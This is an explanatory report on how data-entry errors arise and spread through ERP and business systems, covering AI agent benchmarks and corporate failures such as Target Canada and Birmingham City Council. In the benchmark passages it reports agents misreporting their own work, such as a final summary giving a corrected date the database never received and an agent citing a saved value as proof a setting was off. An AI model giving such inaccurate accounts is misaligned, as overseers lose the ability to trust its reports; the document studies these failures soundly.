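Finding values in medical records produced more than 20 times as many errors as typing in a form. Clerks do both kinds of work. They copy invoice numbers, which is like typing in a form, and they choose accounts for items such as "40 seals as agreed with Jan, less the two returned", which is more like searching a patient's records. The 0.29% error rate for typing is therefore not a fair benchmark for an agent that interprets invoices.

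Individual studies varied widely around these averages, finding errors in 0.04% to 6.5% of fields when one person typed data into a form. Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, and that researchers may be more willing to publish low rates. The studies also predate most web-based forms, which can reject some errors as people type.

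If errors are independent, the 47% that Nagle and colleagues found corresponds, by the same arithmetic, to errors in about 4–6% of fields. That is closer to the error rate for searching medical records than to the rate for typing.

But errors often cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives error rates per value and per participant for four medical research sites, before staff corrected the errors. At the worst site, 2.12% of values were wrong and 44% of participants had at least one error in their data. Each participant had about 690 values, so independent errors at that rate would have affected practically everyone. Instead, the affected participants averaged about 33 errors each. The same can happen in an ERP system, where a clerk or agent who picks the wrong supplier may also get the address, payment terms and bank details wrong.

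The error rate per transaction depends on how many values people enter. The pump seal purchase in the first section has five records, from request to payment, but people enter only 14 new values and the software copies the rest. If 0.5% of entered values are wrong, 6.8% of such purchases would contain at least one original mistake. Treating the five records as 100 independent fields would give 39%. Counting wrong records would also exaggerate the number of mistakes, because a wrong account on the request reappears on the order, the invoice and the ledger entry.

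Agent benchmarks often report the share of whole tasks that an agent gets right, which is a much stricter measure than accuracy per field. ERP-Bench tasks have an average of 84 conditions. If each condition were one value to enter, a clerk who gets 99.5% of values right would complete only 66% of tasks without a mistake.

### Errors in the accounts

Evidence on the accuracy of accounts comes mainly from auditors. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* summarises a 1981 study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter, which measured the share of line items, such as individual customer balances, that were wrong. The median error rate was 2.4% in audits of money owed by customers and 15.4% in audits of inventory. These rates are probably too high for a typical company, because the study used only audits with enough errors to analyse.

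*Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) analysed 160 audit samples taken after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened the rules on company accounts. Errors were significantly rarer and smaller than in older research.

Both sets of figures cover only the errors that auditors noticed. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out that such studies assume auditors miss few errors, or that the missed errors resemble the ones they find. This is doubtful for valid-but-wrong entries because they look normal, so the true error rate is probably higher than the reported one.

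### What makes a record good enough

Researchers usually define data quality as fitness for use. A monthly stock figure may be good enough for the annual accounts but useless for promising a delivery tomorrow. They break quality down into several dimensions, and a record can do well on three of the main ones and fail the fourth:

| Dimension | Meaning | Example that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
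| Accuracy | The value matches the facts | Every document charges the pump seals to office supplies |
| Completeness | No necessary value is missing | A new supplier's record has no tax number |
| Consistency | Related records agree | Purchasing lists 40 seals, and the warehouse lists the same seals as 4 because it counts boxes of ten |
| Timeliness | The data is recent enough for its purpose | Last night's stock figure was right, but the factory has used 15 seals since |

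Records can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the accuracy example, the software copied the account from one document to the next, so the documents' agreement is no evidence that the account is right.

An AI agent can act on bad data even when the company's database is correct, because it may also rely on its memory, the notes it kept from earlier work. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work with AI at nine organisations. One described a coding agent that behaved strangely because its memory contained faulty information. It recovered only after someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. This evidence is limited, since only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth and more than half of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems.

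### Correct reasoning from wrong records

Researchers were studying how bad data affects AI before companies had agents. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and Africa in 2020 who worked on high-stakes uses such as detecting cancer and predicting landslides. The researchers used the term "data cascades" for problems that begin in the data and build up into harm later. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one example, developers trained an eye disease detection model on clean images, and it failed in clinics when the images had specks of dust on them.

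These practitioners were training their own models, while an agent in an ERP system mostly uses a finished model and looks up the company's records as it works. Bad data therefore affects the agent more directly. Suppose the maintenance team needs 40 seals and the stock record lists 60, but only 35 are on the shelf. An agent that reasons correctly from the record will order none, and the team will be five short. A clerk using the same record would make the same mistake, unless someone from the warehouse had mentioned that stock was low.

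Inaccurate master data causes similar errors. If a supplier's record gives a delivery time of three days and the supplier now takes ten, an agent can follow every rule and still order too late. If clerks have been charging seals to office supplies for years, an agent that learns from past invoices, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does, may suggest the same account. Better reasoning helps only if the agent has other evidence to compare with the record, such as a recent email from the supplier.

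ERP-Bench can't measure the problem of inaccurate records well, because its fictional company has no physical stock that could differ from the database. If the database lists 27 privacy panels, the agent can rely on that number. The same agent would probably produce more wrong outcomes at real companies, but inaccurate records would cause some of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers would have to give agents and clerks the same task, records and checks to find out whether agents make more mistakes. The task has to match because error rates differ so much between typing and interpretation, and the records have to match because a wrong delivery time would mislead a clerk as well as an agent. If a colleague has already corrected the clerk's entries, while the agent's come straight from its first attempt, the clerk will seem more accurate than they are.

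*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012), a medical study, shows how to test the accuracy of data entry. The researchers took questionnaires from 200 randomly chosen patients and entered each one by scanning software, by typing it once and by typing it twice. They then compared the share of correct entries per question and per form.

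To compare models with accountants, researchers also need correct answers that come from neither group. *Crypto Accounting Bench* can't show whether models are more accurate than accountants, because it used the accountants' own entries as the answer key.

Among the agent tests in the previous section, the accounting benchmark by Benchek and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because accountants did some of its tasks with the same files as the models. The accountants missed about 1% of the criteria on those tasks, while the best model missed 44% on the full set. The gap on ordinary work is probably smaller, since the team chose tasks that models found hard. The accountants were also doing the tasks to check the answer key, and a clerk with a hundred other invoices to process might have been less careful.

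## How does one wrong entry spread to other records and decisions?

A wrong entry spreads when another record, calculation or person relies on it. Later steps can then give wrong results even when they work as intended. If an agent orders gloves at the wrong price, the clerk who books the delivery and the accountant who reports the month's profit will both produce wrong figures even if they make no mistakes themselves.

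Errors spread in seven main ways, such as when data is copied between documents or when agents use old entries as examples. One error often spreads in several of these ways.

### Copying into later documents

Suppose a company buys work gloves to resell. The supplier charges €36 for a box of 12 pairs, which is €3 a pair. An agent orders 480 pairs and enters €36 in a field that the software reads as the price per pair. The order goes out, the gloves arrive, and customers buy 300 pairs before anyone notices the error.

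| | Correct | Recorded | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order total | €1,440 | €17,280 | €15,840 |
| Stock value on delivery | €1,440 | €17,280 | €15,840 |
| Cost of the 300 pairs sold | €900 | €10,800 | €9,900 |
| Value of the 180 pairs left | €540 | €6,480 | €5,940 |

The software copies the price from the order to the goods receipt and uses it to value the stock. The warehouse clerk counts 480 pairs and confirms the delivery because the quantity is right. As the gloves sell, their recorded cost moves from the stock account to cost of sales, the account for what the company paid for the goods it has sold.

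If the gloves sell for €5 a pair, the 300 pairs bring in €1,500, of which €600 is profit. The records instead show a loss of €9,300, so a sales manager who trusts them might raise the price or stop selling gloves.

The books still balance. On delivery, the software credits €17,280 to the holding account for goods not yet invoiced. The supplier's bill clears only €1,440 of that, leaving €15,840 that looks like a debt. This balance equals the €5,940 of excess stock value plus the €9,900 missing from profit, so both sides of the accounts are wrong by the same amount. A three-way match would normally stop the invoice, but the stock value is already wrong by then.

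The error can also affect the recorded cost of gloves from other deliveries, because many companies value identical goods at their average cost. If the warehouse already held 520 pairs bought at €3, the average would rise to €18.84 a pair, and the recorded cost of every later sale would include part of the error.

### Reuse of master data

The glove error would spread further if the agent entered the price in the product's master record. Every new order for the gloves would then default to €36 a pair, including orders that clerks place without an agent.

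*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar error through a customer record. The study tested 14 models on 106 tasks in 23 open-source business applications. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a client called Arcturus Digital in BigCapital, an accounting program. BigCapital classifies a customer as a company or an individual based on the names entered. The agent entered a contact's name, Elena Vasquez, along with the company's name, which created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez.

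The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that customer. When it opened a balance report to check its work, it saw "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000 and concluded that it had succeeded.

The test's check for the customer record was worth only one of 33 points, but the agent lost ten because of the mistake. Four later checks found no invoices, payment or balance under Arcturus Digital. Shi and colleagues list results for nine models on this task, six of which failed to create the company customer. The other three created it but got some of the invoices, payment dates or balances wrong.

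Losing 30% of the points probably overstates the harm to a business, because the $55,000 balance was right and an accountant reading the report would probably recognise the client. But a program that looked up Arcturus Digital for a credit check or a payment reminder would not find the balance.

### Automatic workflows

When an agent changes a field, the change can start further steps that the agent never sees. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support, equipment tracking and internal requests. Its records trigger each other much as records in an ERP system do, although ServiceNow is not one. The test copy contained more than 4,000 business rules, which change data as soon as a condition is met, and 55 active workflows, which run longer sequences of steps.

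In one example, an agent must assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to an employee who already has three. Both require exactly the employee's security clearance level, and company policy forbids giving anyone equipment above their level.

1. The agent assigns D, and the software reports success.
2. D is the employee's fourth item. A workflow responds by lowering the employee's clearance by one level, as it does for anyone with more than three.
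3. The lower clearance starts a second workflow, which takes away any equipment that now requires a higher level than the employee has.
4. The agent assigns E, relying on the clearance it read at the start. The software reports success again, but the assignment now breaks the policy.

The agent receives two success messages and no sign that the clearance has changed. Its entries were correct when it started, but it failed to check the clearance again after its first change.

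Even a routine change can cause many others. When an agent updated a single incident, the record of an IT problem, the system logged 88 changes in four tables, with 78 new values and 10 altered ones. Most were probably harmless, because three of the four tables track things like response times and service deadlines. But an incorrect status or assignment would affect those measurements too. Gupta and colleagues' count excludes background system tables, where some actions cause hundreds of further changes.

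Four models then attempted 50 tasks that averaged 13 steps. In one version, the models received only the software's ordinary responses. In the other, they also received a log of every database change, including those made by workflows.

| Model | Ordinary responses: task done | Ordinary responses: done without breaking a rule | Change logs: task done | Change logs: done without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
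| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks and broke a rule in 14 of them. A company that checked only whether the work was done would have counted all 16 as successes.

There are only 50 tasks, so each one is 2% of the total, and the worst and best models with ordinary responses are only three tasks apart. The tasks are variations on ten templates, and experts built each template around a rule that a hidden workflow would cause the agent to break. The results therefore show how agents cope with such traps but are weak evidence of how often ordinary work contains one. Suppliers have since replaced all four models.

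Every model did better with the logs, so part of the problem was missing information. The rest was poor reasoning, since even the best model completed only 15 of 50 tasks cleanly when it could see every change. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the rules. The agents had instructions to report these tasks, but none of the models identified them correctly.

Agents can't easily predict the side effects themselves either. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list all the changes an action would cause. On average, the models got the full list right 5–9% of the time. Giving every agent the logs would help, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per task from $1.79 to $3.60, and many companies restrict access to such logs.

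An agent may also misunderstand how the software will read a value. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that tried to turn off an automatic email reply by entering text in a true-or-false setting. The software treated any text as true, so the reply stayed on, but the agent quoted the saved value as evidence that it was off. If an approval field worked the same way, entering "no" could release an invoice for payment.

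### Planning runs

ERP systems run planning programs, often overnight, to calculate what to buy and make. For each product, the program adds expected deliveries to the stock on record and subtracts what the company will need. If the result is below zero or a set minimum, the program proposes or creates an order.

Suppose a factory has 60 pump seals and receives four boxes of ten, so it now has 100. An agent enters the delivery as 4 seals, and the record shows 64. If the factory needs 90 seals next month, the planning program orders 26 unnecessary seals.

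If the agent makes the opposite mistake and enters 400 seals, the record shows 460 and the program orders nothing. After the factory has used 100 seals, the shelf is empty, but the record still shows 360.

The second mistake is harder to find because a missing order leaves no document, while surplus seals take up space and come with an order that someone can question. This fits the British grocer's recount, which raised sales only for items with overstated stock.

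Planning programs also multiply errors. Manufacturers keep a parts list for each product, called a bill of materials. If an agent enters 20 seals per pump when each pump needs two, the program plans for 1,000 seals instead of 100 on an order for 50 pumps. It repeats the error for every pump order until someone corrects the list.

Sometimes a planning error has no effect. If the factory needed only 60 seals next month, it would have enough whether it had 64 or 100 in stock. Whoever finds a wrong stock figure therefore has to check both the size of the error and what the company decided while the figure was wrong.

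### Totals in the ledger

Financial reports add up thousands of ledger entries, so one entry posted to the wrong account can change a company's reported profit for years. Suppose a company pays €60,000 at the start of the year for a machine overhaul that keeps it running for another five years. Accountants would normally record this as an asset and depreciate it by €12,000 a year. But an agent sees the word "overhaul" on the invoice and records the payment as a repair, so the full €60,000 counts as a cost in the first year.

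| Year | Correct cost | Recorded cost | Effect on profit | Machine undervalued at year end by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,000 | €60,000 | €48,000 too low | €48,000 |
| 2 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 too high | €36,000 |
| 3 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 too high | €24,000 |
| 4 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 too high | €12,000 |
| 5 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 too high | €0 |

Over five years the effects on profit cancel out, but each year's figure is wrong. The factory manager appears to have overspent on repairs in the first year. If the company bases the second year's repair budget on the first year's recorded spending, the budget will be too high. If a bank loan requires the company to earn a minimum profit, the bank may wrongly conclude that the company has breached the terms.

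The request, the order and the invoice all show €60,000 and the repairs account, and the company does owe the supplier €60,000. The invoice would therefore pass both a three-way match and a comparison with the bank statement. Someone would have to know what the work did to the machine to find the mistake.

Repeating the mistake makes it less visible in profit. Suppose the company overhauls one such machine every year and always charges the work to repairs. Profit is €48,000 too low in the first year, then €36,000, €24,000 and €12,000 too low. From the fifth year on, profit is correct, because the company should by then be charging €12,000 for each of five overhauls. But the accounts still leave out €120,000 of assets at the end of each of those years, for as long as the practice continues.

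Totals can also hide errors. If an agent charges €5,000 of the sales department's travel to the engineering department, the company's total travel cost is right, but both departments' figures are wrong. The engineering manager has reason to ask about the extra €5,000, which the finance chief can't see in the total.

### Exports to other systems

Data also leaves the ERP system for warehouse software, banks, customers, suppliers and spreadsheets. Correcting the original does not necessarily correct the copies.

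*The unavoidable consequence of multiple IS integration* (Lairet and Rowe, 2024) examines 15 small cases from three supply chains and identifies twelve negative effects of connecting information systems. Four of these effects are specific to systems that several organisations share. A problem in one organisation could carry over to others using the same system.

*Understanding the Undesirable Effects of Using Interorganizational Systems and Integrated Information Systems* (Lairet, Rowe and Geffroy, 2016) draws on interviews with 27 people at nine companies that made, distributed or transported food and cars. At six of the companies, users had to work with data that didn't fit together. One managed some products by the kilo and others by the piece, and could not get the weight of the products counted by the piece out of the system. At four companies, the records lagged behind events, as when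 a supplier had delivered goods that the software did not yet show in stock. Another user tracked cargo at sea in a separate system until it reached a warehouse, because tracking it in the ERP system would have taken too many manual steps.

These studies show what can go wrong but not how often, and neither is about AI agents. Connecting systems improves accuracy because clerks no longer retype data. A company that connects its systems may therefore make fewer new mistakes but spread the remaining ones faster.

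Units are a particular risk. In the glove order, the agent confused boxes with pairs in the price, and the same can happen to a quantity. If the company orders 480 pairs from a supplier whose software counts in boxes, and the unit is lost in transmission, the supplier's records will show an order for 480 boxes, or 5,760 pairs. Both databases then contain the number 480, so simply comparing the numbers won't reveal the error.

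### Past entries as precedent

Clerks often look up how a colleague booked the last similar invoice, and agents such as Microsoft's Payables Agent do the same. Once someone has wrongly posted a machine overhaul to repairs, that entry becomes evidence that overhauls belong there. If the agent follows it and a reviewer accepts the suggestion, the next search finds two wrong entries.

Errors in past records can also distort an agent's estimates. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a finance agent that calculates accruals, the costs a company records before the invoice arrives. The agent relies partly on historical patterns, so €60,000 wrongly charged to repairs could raise its estimate of next year's repair costs.

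*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this feedback in agents that keep a memory of earlier work. An agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, does the new task badly because of it, and stores that attempt as another example. In a driving task, agents that learned from their own stored attempts performed worse than agents with error-free examples.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing an old error from turning it into a general lesson. In the overhaul example, the agent might copy the repairs account from one old invoice, or it might add a note to its memory that overhauls always go to repairs. The note is more troublesome because it can remain after the original entry is corrected. An accountant who reverses the posting in the ledger may not know that the note exists.

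*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested how much one wrong lesson affects an agent, using retail tasks selected because the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. The agent made the expected error in 50% of 60 runs with the lesson and in 30% without it. Removing the lesson raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 55%, and correcting it worked even better.

The wrong lesson made the error more common, but the agent also made it in 30% of runs without the lesson. The test used only one model, MiniMax-M2.1, on cases chosen because the lesson was wrong. The driving and retail experiments can't show how quickly a wrong account would spread through a real ledger, where accountants correct some entries and agents may see hundreds of good examples alongside one bad one.

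### Errors that build up within one agent run

An agent can also carry an error forward within a single task, even when no workflow or planning program is involved. For example, it may base its tenth step on a wrong result from its third. If the error exists only in the agent's notes, the company can fix it by restarting the run. But once the agent has saved wrong records, a restart will not remove them, and the new run may read them as facts.

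Shi and colleagues describe an expense claim in which Claude Opus 4.6 created a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March. The agent wrote down that it had to fix the date and clicked the edit button. Forty-one steps later, its notes listed the bill as created and paid, with no mention of the date. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March, but the database still had 19 March. A one-day error is harmless in the middle of a month, but at the end it can move a cost into the wrong accounting period.

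*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one wrong answer leads to another. AI agents analysed data from three fictional businesses and answered 58 questions, many of which built on each other. The agents entered no transactions, so the results are evidence about how errors spread in agents' reasoning, not in ERP records.

The researchers examined 252 answers that fell short of full marks, from four combinations of a model and an agent program. About 60% were isolated mistakes, 13.5% caused further mistakes, and 26.2% used a wrong result from an earlier answer. Each mistake that spread led to about two more flawed answers on average. The last two groups together accounted for 42% of the lost points.

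An answer that relies on a faulty result can still be correct. In two of the businesses, between 29% and 64% of the graded answers that relied on a faulty result were wrong because of it, depending on the agent. In several runs of one case, agents had to list the customer problems that lacked an approved help document, and they listed two correct problems and two incorrect ones. A later question needed only the two correct ones, so the agents still answered it correctly.

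Where a mistake occurs can matter more than how many mistakes there are. Two agent programs used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the travel agency's data. One lost 30% of the available points, all to isolated mistakes. The other lost 23% to isolated mistakes but 41% in total, because some of its early errors affected later answers. Several later questions depended on how it had sorted advertising images into a fixed list of categories.

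*DAComp* (2025) found a similar pattern when agents wrote programs that pass data through several stages of calculation. For strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculation errors inherited from an earlier stage were about three times as common as those that began in the stage itself.

AccountingBench, an older accounting test, covered a longer period. The research team Penrose Labs had models close a software company's books month by month, using a year of real financial data. The company had millions of dollars in revenue. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but drifted more than 15% away, or about half a million dollars, as the year went on.

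Some of this drift occurs because balances such as cash, stock and debts carry over from one month to the next, so an uncorrected error from January is still there in June. But if each month added an error of less than 1%, always in the same direction, a steady balance would be less than 12% off after a year. The models therefore probably made more or larger mistakes in later months. The researchers report that models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, struggled to correct them, and then gave up and added new errors.

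AccountingBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its results are best treated as historical. The newer accounting benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp consists of separate tasks, so its scores can't show whether current models would still drift over a year of linked monthly closes.

### What determines how far an error reaches

Long before companies had AI agents, Ballou and Pazer (1985) modeled how errors spread through information systems in *Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems*. They start with a diagram of how data moves through a company's systems and assign possible errors to each input and processing step. They then calculate, step by step, how large the error could become in each final report. A company can use the results to compare where a check would help most.

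The size of the original mistake is a poor guide to its final effect, so the calculation has to follow the error through each step. In the glove order, multiplying by the quantity turns an error of €33 per pair into €15,840, and selling some of the gloves splits that amount between stock and cost of sales. In a planning program, a small error may lead to an unnecessary order or have no effect.

Ballou and Pazer's method requires a reliable map of which data feeds which result. Building one is manageable for a single purchase but much harder for a system like Gupta and colleagues' copy of ServiceNow, which has thousands of rules that can trigger one another.

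Even without a full map of dependencies, a company can roughly estimate an error's reach by counting the records that depend on the wrong entry. Master data and other shared values therefore deserve more careful checking than their size suggests, as the customer record in BigCapital shows.

The longer a wrong entry stays uncorrected, the more records come to depend on it. When an agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier paid weekly, the company sends at most one payment to that account if someone notices within three days, but ten if no one notices for ten weeks. The effect depends on how many times the system uses the value before someone corrects it, and an automatic workflow may use it within seconds. In the clearance example, even hourly checks by a supervisor would have been too late to prevent the change.

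Some effects are also much harder to reverse than others. An accountant who finds the glove error after 300 sales can reduce the value of the remaining 180 pairs and post a €9,900 correction to cost of sales. If the company has already closed its books for the year, the accountant will normally post the correction in the next year, unless the error is large enough to require a restatement. The first year's profit then stays €9,900 too low, and the correction overstates the next year's profit by the same amount.

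Money is harder to get back. Some companies agree with a supplier to pay on the basis of the order and the delivery, without waiting for an invoice. Under such an agreement, the company would have paid €17,280 for the gloves and would have to ask the supplier to return €15,840. Correcting the ledger also can't bring back customers who left when the sales manager raised the price.

Undoing the original action may not undo what followed it. In the clearance example, the agent could take equipment D back from the employee, but neither workflow would raise the clearance level again. Someone would have to find out that the level had changed, restore it by hand and then return any equipment the second workflow had removed. Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally did not try to reverse the violations they had caused.

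## What happened when wrong data spread through real organisations?

Few organisations publish how a wrong entry moved through their systems. The detailed accounts come from failures large enough for auditors, courts or journalists to investigate, such as those at Target Canada, Nike, Birmingham City Council and Canada's federal pay service. In all four cases, none of which involved an AI agent, people and conventional software produced the wrong data, and other people and programs then relied on it.

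### Target Canada: wrong product data

In 2011 the American discount retailer Target paid $1.8 billion for the store leases of the Canadian chain Zellers. It planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013, partly to avoid paying rent on empty buildings. Adapting its American software to handle Canadian dollars and French characters would have taken too long, so Target bought an SAP system and gave itself about two years to set it up. Other Canadian retailers had struggled with SAP, but Target blamed this on mistakes in converting their old data, and it had no old data to convert.

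Target had to enter about 75,000 products. The people getting the details from suppliers were mostly young assistants with a few weeks' training. Canadian Business interviewed nearly 30 former employees for the first anniversary of the bankruptcy, and one recalled that "nobody told them it had to be right". The assistants entered inches instead of centimetres, swapped width and length, chose the wrong currency and left out required details. The software accepted these errors because Target had not yet installed a check for them.

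Investigators at Target estimated that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98–99% in the US. If they meant that 30% of individual fields were correct, most of the database was wrong. If they meant that 30% of product records had no errors, the assistants may not have been especially careless. Each product had 50 to 80 fields, and with 50 fields and independent errors, a 2.4% error rate per field would leave only 30% of records correct (0.976^50).

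SAP fed this data to a program that forecast demand and restocked the stores, and to another that ran the warehouses. The same kind of mistake could therefore cause trouble in several places:

| Wrong or missing data | What happened |
|---|---|
| Product dimensions | Goods didn't fit into shipping containers or onto shelves, and the restocking program miscalculated how much a shelf could hold |
| Tariff code | Goods from overseas got stuck on the way |
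| Number of items per box | The warehouse program could not process the delivery |

If someone at headquarters recorded an order of 1,000 toothbrushes as ten boxes of 100, but they arrived as four boxes of 250, the warehouse program had no record of a matching shipment. Workers had to set the boxes aside even though the quantity was right. Some workers got around this by altering shipments to match the record. If a crate held ten packs of paper towels and the record said 12, they cut it open, added two packs and taped it shut. This got the towels to a store but removed the evidence that the record was wrong.

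By the fall of 2013, Target's three distribution centres were overflowing while customers complained about empty shelves. SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) reports that more goods were coming in than going out. The company rented extra storage, then struggled to find what it had put there. Head office often couldn't see the shortages because its software listed products as in stock. The merchandising team heard about them when angry store staff phoned.

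Target had noticed the bad data long before this. Problems with containers and tariff codes appeared in 2012, when Target began ordering for its first stores. That fall, the merchandising department stopped its normal work to check every value with suppliers. A buyer with 1,500 products had 75,000 to 120,000 values to check. The planned "data week" took two weeks. Employees could not correct SAP themselves and had to send the checked data to a Target office in India. One former employee said that contractors there sometimes mixed up correct data, while another said they mostly did a good job.

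The clean-up removed the worst errors, but product dimensions were still unreliable when the first three stores opened in March 2013. Target's president for Canada, Tony Fisher, switched off automatic restocking, and employees had to walk round and check each shelf.

Other problems stayed hidden until 2014. Managers judged the analysts responsible for restocking by the share of their products that were in stock. Some analysts discovered that turning off automatic restocking for a product stopped the software from reporting it as out of stock. This improved their figures, but the warehouse got no request for more. When a small group of employees found out, Fisher's successor ordered the function back on, and management saw for the first time how few products the stores really had.

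Target and some of its larger suppliers also disagreed about what a date meant. Target thought it was the day goods would reach the warehouse, and the suppliers thought it was the day to send them, so Target could count a delivery as late when the supplier considered it on time. Former employees disagree about how much harm this did.

In 2014, Target finally installed a check that blocked an order if, for example, a product's barcode number was a digit short. Its American software already had such checks.

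Target reported a loss of US$941 million in Canada for 2013. In January 2015, a little over two years after data week, the Canadian company filed for protection from its creditors. It had spent $7 billion on the expansion, and about 17,600 people lost their jobs.

Bad data explains only part of what went wrong at Target Canada. Buyers had relied on far too optimistic sales forecasts from Target's American headquarters, so the warehouses would have had too much stock even with perfect product records. Fortune (2015) also mentions poor locations and high prices, and a retail consultant told Canada's Trade Commissioner Service that the main mistake was opening 124 stores and three distribution centres at roughly the same time. Accounts from inside the company come mostly from anonymous former staff. Target would not comment on specific issues, and Accenture, its main consultant on SAP, said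 an independent review had found no connection between its work and the problems.

By the holiday season of 2014, the stores were much better stocked. When Target's new chief executive visited in January, he saw full shelves but few customers.

### Nike: wrong forecasts

A program can produce wrong orders even when no one has mistyped a product record, as happened at Nike. In June 2000 the company started using planning software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes. The software's forecasts were too high for some slow-selling models and too low for some popular ones, and Nike sent these figures to its factories as orders. Shoes take months to make and ship, so Nike had committed much of the money before sales could show that the forecasts were wrong.

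Nike told investors about the problem in February 2001, about eight months after the launch. It estimated the lost sales at about $100 million for the quarter, and its share price fell by roughly a fifth. Nike could sell surplus shoes at a discount, but it lost the sales of popular shoes it hadn't ordered.

Nike blamed the software, and i2 blamed the way Nike had set it up. The public accounts don't establish how much of the error came from bad input and how much from the calculation. Either way, the factories received a valid order for the wrong shoes.

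### Birmingham City Council: failed bank reconciliation

Birmingham City Council, the largest local authority in Europe, serves more than 1.1 million people. In April 2022 it replaced its old SAP system with Oracle Fusion, a cloud-based ERP system. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) reports that the council did so without a dummy run or a period of running both systems side by side.

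The central fault was in bank reconciliation, the comparison of the council's books with its bank statements. The council had planned to change its procedures to fit Oracle's standard functions, but Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reports that the council adapted the software to its existing procedures instead. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that the reconciliation tool was custom-built and that the council had not tested it before launch.

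Brackley and Leaver describe tens of thousands of cash transactions that council staff could not trace to the accounts, including local taxes, payments to suppliers and school budgets. For example, if a resident pays £150 of council tax and the software can't match the payment to their account, the money reaches the bank but the council's books still list £150 as unpaid. The council then can't tell whether to send a reminder.

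The problem then reached people who never used the finance system. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* reports that head teachers waited months to learn their budgets and that schools faced threats of bailiffs over unpaid bills. Council departments received no budget monitoring reports in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 financial years, so managers made spending decisions without knowing how much money they had left. The council also struggled to collect overdue debts.

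Staff knew early on that something was wrong, because the council had to hire many temporary workers to investigate and correct more than 70,000 transaction errors by hand. But elected councillors and the public heard little about it for over a year. An audit committee member said senior staff had "batted away" concerns, according to The Conversation. Grant Thornton, the council's auditor, later found that either bad news was unwelcome or officials felt uncomfortable passing it on.

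Novaknown cites a Birmingham Mail report that the council signed certificates of completion in October 2022 for the companies that installed the system, despite "a large volume of issues", and that one of the companies later used the certificates to defend its work.

In January 2024, almost two years after the launch, the auditor said the council was still several months from having auditable accounts for 2022–23. The council also had no reliable starting point for its next budget. Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) announced the auditor's full report on the failure in February 2025.

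By then the council had decided to set up Oracle again from scratch. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* reports that in January 2026 the auditor warned that the process for preparing data for the move was not well established, particularly in finance. The council postponed the launch from April to July, and the rebuilt system went live in August 2026. Its programme director reported no "showstopper" faults. This is an early assessment by the person in charge, and auditors have yet to examine a full year of accounts from the new system.

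Staff had therefore worked with the first version for more than four years, during which it had improved. In March 2026 the council's finance director said it was now producing reliable information (Brock, 2026, *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay*), but an opposition councillor complained at the same meeting that it still didn't fully work.

Published figures for the cost differ because they cover different things:

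| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £20 million | The original budget from 2019 |
| £128.1 million | Spending on both attempts, as reported in November 2026 |
| £144 million | The council's forecast for 2018–19 to 2027–28, including support for the faulty system |
| £216.5 million | Brackley and Leaver's 2024 estimate up to April 2026, including £85.5 million in lost savings and tax income |

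The last figure is the most debatable because it includes £69 million of planned savings that the council wrote off in 2023–24, some of which might have failed even with working accounts.

Experts also disagree about how much Oracle contributed to the council's wider crisis. In September 2023 the council declared that it could not balance its budget, and mainly blamed the compensation it might owe to women it had underpaid. Brackley and Leaver, whose report three trade unions commissioned, consider Oracle a more likely cause of the immediate shortfall. The council's auditor, Grant Thornton (2024), called Oracle a contributory factor but not a fundamental one. It also called the report's description of the auditor's role inaccurate and misleading. Both sides agree that the council lost control of its finances after Oracle was launched.

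### Phoenix: corrections that caused more errors

In early 2016 Canada's federal government introduced Phoenix, a system for paying about 290,000 employees. To save time and money, managers had removed some functions from the project, including one for processing retroactive pay. The government had also moved much of the work to a new pay centre with fewer and less experienced advisers.

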